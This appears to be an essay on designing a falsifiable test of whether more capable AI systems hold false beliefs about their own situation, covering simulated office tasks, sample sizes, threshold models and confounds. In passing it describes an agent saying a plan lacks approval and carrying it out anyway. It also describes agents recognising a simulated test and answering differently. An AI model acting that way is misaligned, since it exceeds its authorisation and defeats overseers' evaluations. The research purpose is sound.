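The claim first has to be specific enough to be proved false. For example, someone might claim that most systems built by present methods and scoring above 170 on a named capability index hold false beliefs about their own situation more than 15% of the time, and that most systems scoring between 150 and 170 do so less than 10% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but researchers would need to set actual thresholds before anyone sees the results.

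The tester also has to choose the measure of stability in advance. With ten measures and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

if the measures are independent. The best main measure is the share of checkable beliefs about its situation that a system gets wrong, counted separately for claims that the tester made true and claims that she made false. This separation exposes a system that believes the same thing either way. Calibration and the other measures can be secondary.

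Next, the tester needs tasks whose answers she controls. She might give an agent a week of simulated office work in which coin tosses decide whether the manager has approved a plan, whether a colleague has changed a file, and whether one of the agent's earlier actions succeeded. The records must contain enough evidence for the agent to work out each answer. The tester should ask the agent what it believes and also watch what it does, because an agent may say that the plan lacks approval and carry it out anyway.

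To match the difficulty to each system, the tester needs a second set of questions for comparison. If she adjusted the original tasks until every system got 90% right, every system would have a false-belief rate of 10%, and the test could never find a threshold. The comparison questions could, for instance, ask the agent to read another company's records and work out whether that company's manager had approved someone else's plan. The tester lengthens the records until the agent gets 90% of these questions right, then asks about the agent's own situation using records of the same length and kind. If it now gets 85% right, the extra errors are related to the questions being about the agent itself.

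To vary capability, researchers can train several sizes of a model on the same data with the same rewards, and give each size different amounts of thinking time. If a small model with a lot of thinking time and a large one with little have the same capability score but very different false-belief rates, the score alone doesn't determine stability. Researchers should repeat the procedure on at least one other developer's models, since a pattern may be peculiar to one model family.

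The tester can then compare three descriptions of the results. Let $p$ be the false-belief rate and $C$ the capability score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no threshold:}\quad & \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} = a + bC\\
\text{kink:}\quad & \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} = a + bC + d\,\max(0,\,C - c^*)\\
\text{jump:}\quad & \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} = a + bC + d\,[C > c^*]
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket in the last line equals 1 if $C$ is above $c^*$ and 0 otherwise. Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps the predicted rate between 0 and 100%. The tester fits the three curves to some of the systems and checks which best predicts the others. She has to hold out entire systems, because predicting new answers from a system that is already in the data is much easier. Some of the held-out systems should be close to the suspected threshold, where a jump and a kink differ most.

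Finally, the tester has to say what would refute the claim. In the example, the claim fails if most of a fair sample of systems above 170 have rates clearly below 15%. If the rate rises smoothly past 15%, the limit works as a cut-off, but it doesn't mark a sudden change. If the rates are too uncertain to place on either side of 15%, the test is inconclusive. If supporters respond to a refutation by raising $c^*$ to 200, they have made a new claim, which needs a new test.

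### How many questions and how many systems

Suppose one system has a false-belief rate of 10% and another has a rate of 15%. To detect the difference, the tester has to ask each system about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15 - 0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

questions. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the systems were equally good, the test would report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect the real difference four times out of five. The same formula gives very different numbers for other rates:

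| Rates to tell apart | Questions per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The last row matters because serious delusions may be rare. Even if a tester sees none in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but an agent that thinks an impostor has replaced its manager will get many related questions wrong in the same run. With ten questions per run and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the tester needs $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as many questions. This raises the number of questions from 680 to about 2,500, which takes 250 runs.

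Thousands of questions are affordable. Finding a threshold is harder because it depends on the number of systems, and nobody can produce new leading models as easily as new questions. Suppose systems of equal capability have false-belief rates that typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points, because their developers trained them differently. With 680 questions, the measurement adds an error of about 1.3 points, for a total spread of

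$$\sqrt{5^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 5.2$$

With 68,000 questions, the total is still 5.0.

Suppose there is a jump of 5 points at a known level of capability, and the tester has six systems below that level and six above. A standard comparison of the two groups would detect the jump about one time in three. To detect it four times out of five, the tester would need about 35 systems.

In practice, the tester wouldn't know in advance where a jump might occur. Twelve systems ranked by capability can be split into a weaker and a stronger group in 11 ways, and each split is a separate comparison. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 43%. The comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The tester can correct for this by requiring a larger difference, but that makes a real jump even harder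 to detect.

Testing related models can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Imagine four generations of models with three sizes in each, where only the three newest models, which are also the most capable, have high false-belief rates. If all twelve models were independent, the chance that the three with high rates would happen to be the three most capable would be 1 in 220. But a single bad batch of training data could have affected the entire newest generation. In that case we have only four independent cases, one of them unusual, and the chance that it would be the most capable is 1 in 4.

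### Other explanations for a decline

Even a well-measured decline may have a cause other than capability. Research from Apple, described in Quanta Magazine, reported "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on surprisingly simple problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames a quirk in how developers trained those models, and says that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. If he is right, people mistook the effect of a training choice, which developers later changed, for a basic limit of reasoning models.

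To separate the effects of training and capability, researchers can train a small and a large model with each of two kinds of reward. Suppose that under one reward the false-belief rate is 10% in the small model and 15% in the large one, while under the other it is 10% in both. Greater size would then be harmful only with the first reward, and developers could avoid the increase in false beliefs by changing the reward. This experiment is expensive with large models, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on developers to run it.

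Tests that have become too easy can make a gradual decline look like a sudden one. After corrections by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 79% and 95% on the six physics benchmarks. If capability were measured with a test on which the best systems all score about 95%, those systems would appear almost equally capable, however much they really differed. On a graph of stability against capability, any difference in their false-belief rates would then look like a vertical drop.

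Correcting a test can also distort it. Ansari and colleagues kept only 116 of the 202 questions in one benchmark, excluding those they found flawed and didn't repair. That was right for a physics test, but a test of beliefs that keeps only questions experts can settle will be less informative about subjects where a system has gone beyond the experts.

Evaluation awareness affects the office test because an agent that recognises the office as simulated may treat every approval in it as fiction. Its answers then show how it thinks about tests. A partial remedy is to use facts from ordinary work. Real backups sometimes fail and real managers sometimes refuse, so a company could later compare its agents' beliefs with its own records. Nothing would be staged, but without the coin toss the company would be less certain about causes.

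Outsiders also don't see a fair sample of models. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, was for internal use and was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If there is a threshold, internal models like this one will probably cross it first.

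Companies also choose which models to release based partly on how they behave. Suppose a company trains 20 models above $c^*$, half of them develop strange beliefs, and it releases only the other half. Outsiders would test those ten and conclude that the threshold doesn't exist. To prevent this, companies would have to register every model above a certain size before testing it, and give outside testers access to the ones they don't release. If a company retrains a model because of its strange beliefs, it should keep a copy from before the retraining, since testing only the retrained version would miss the failure.
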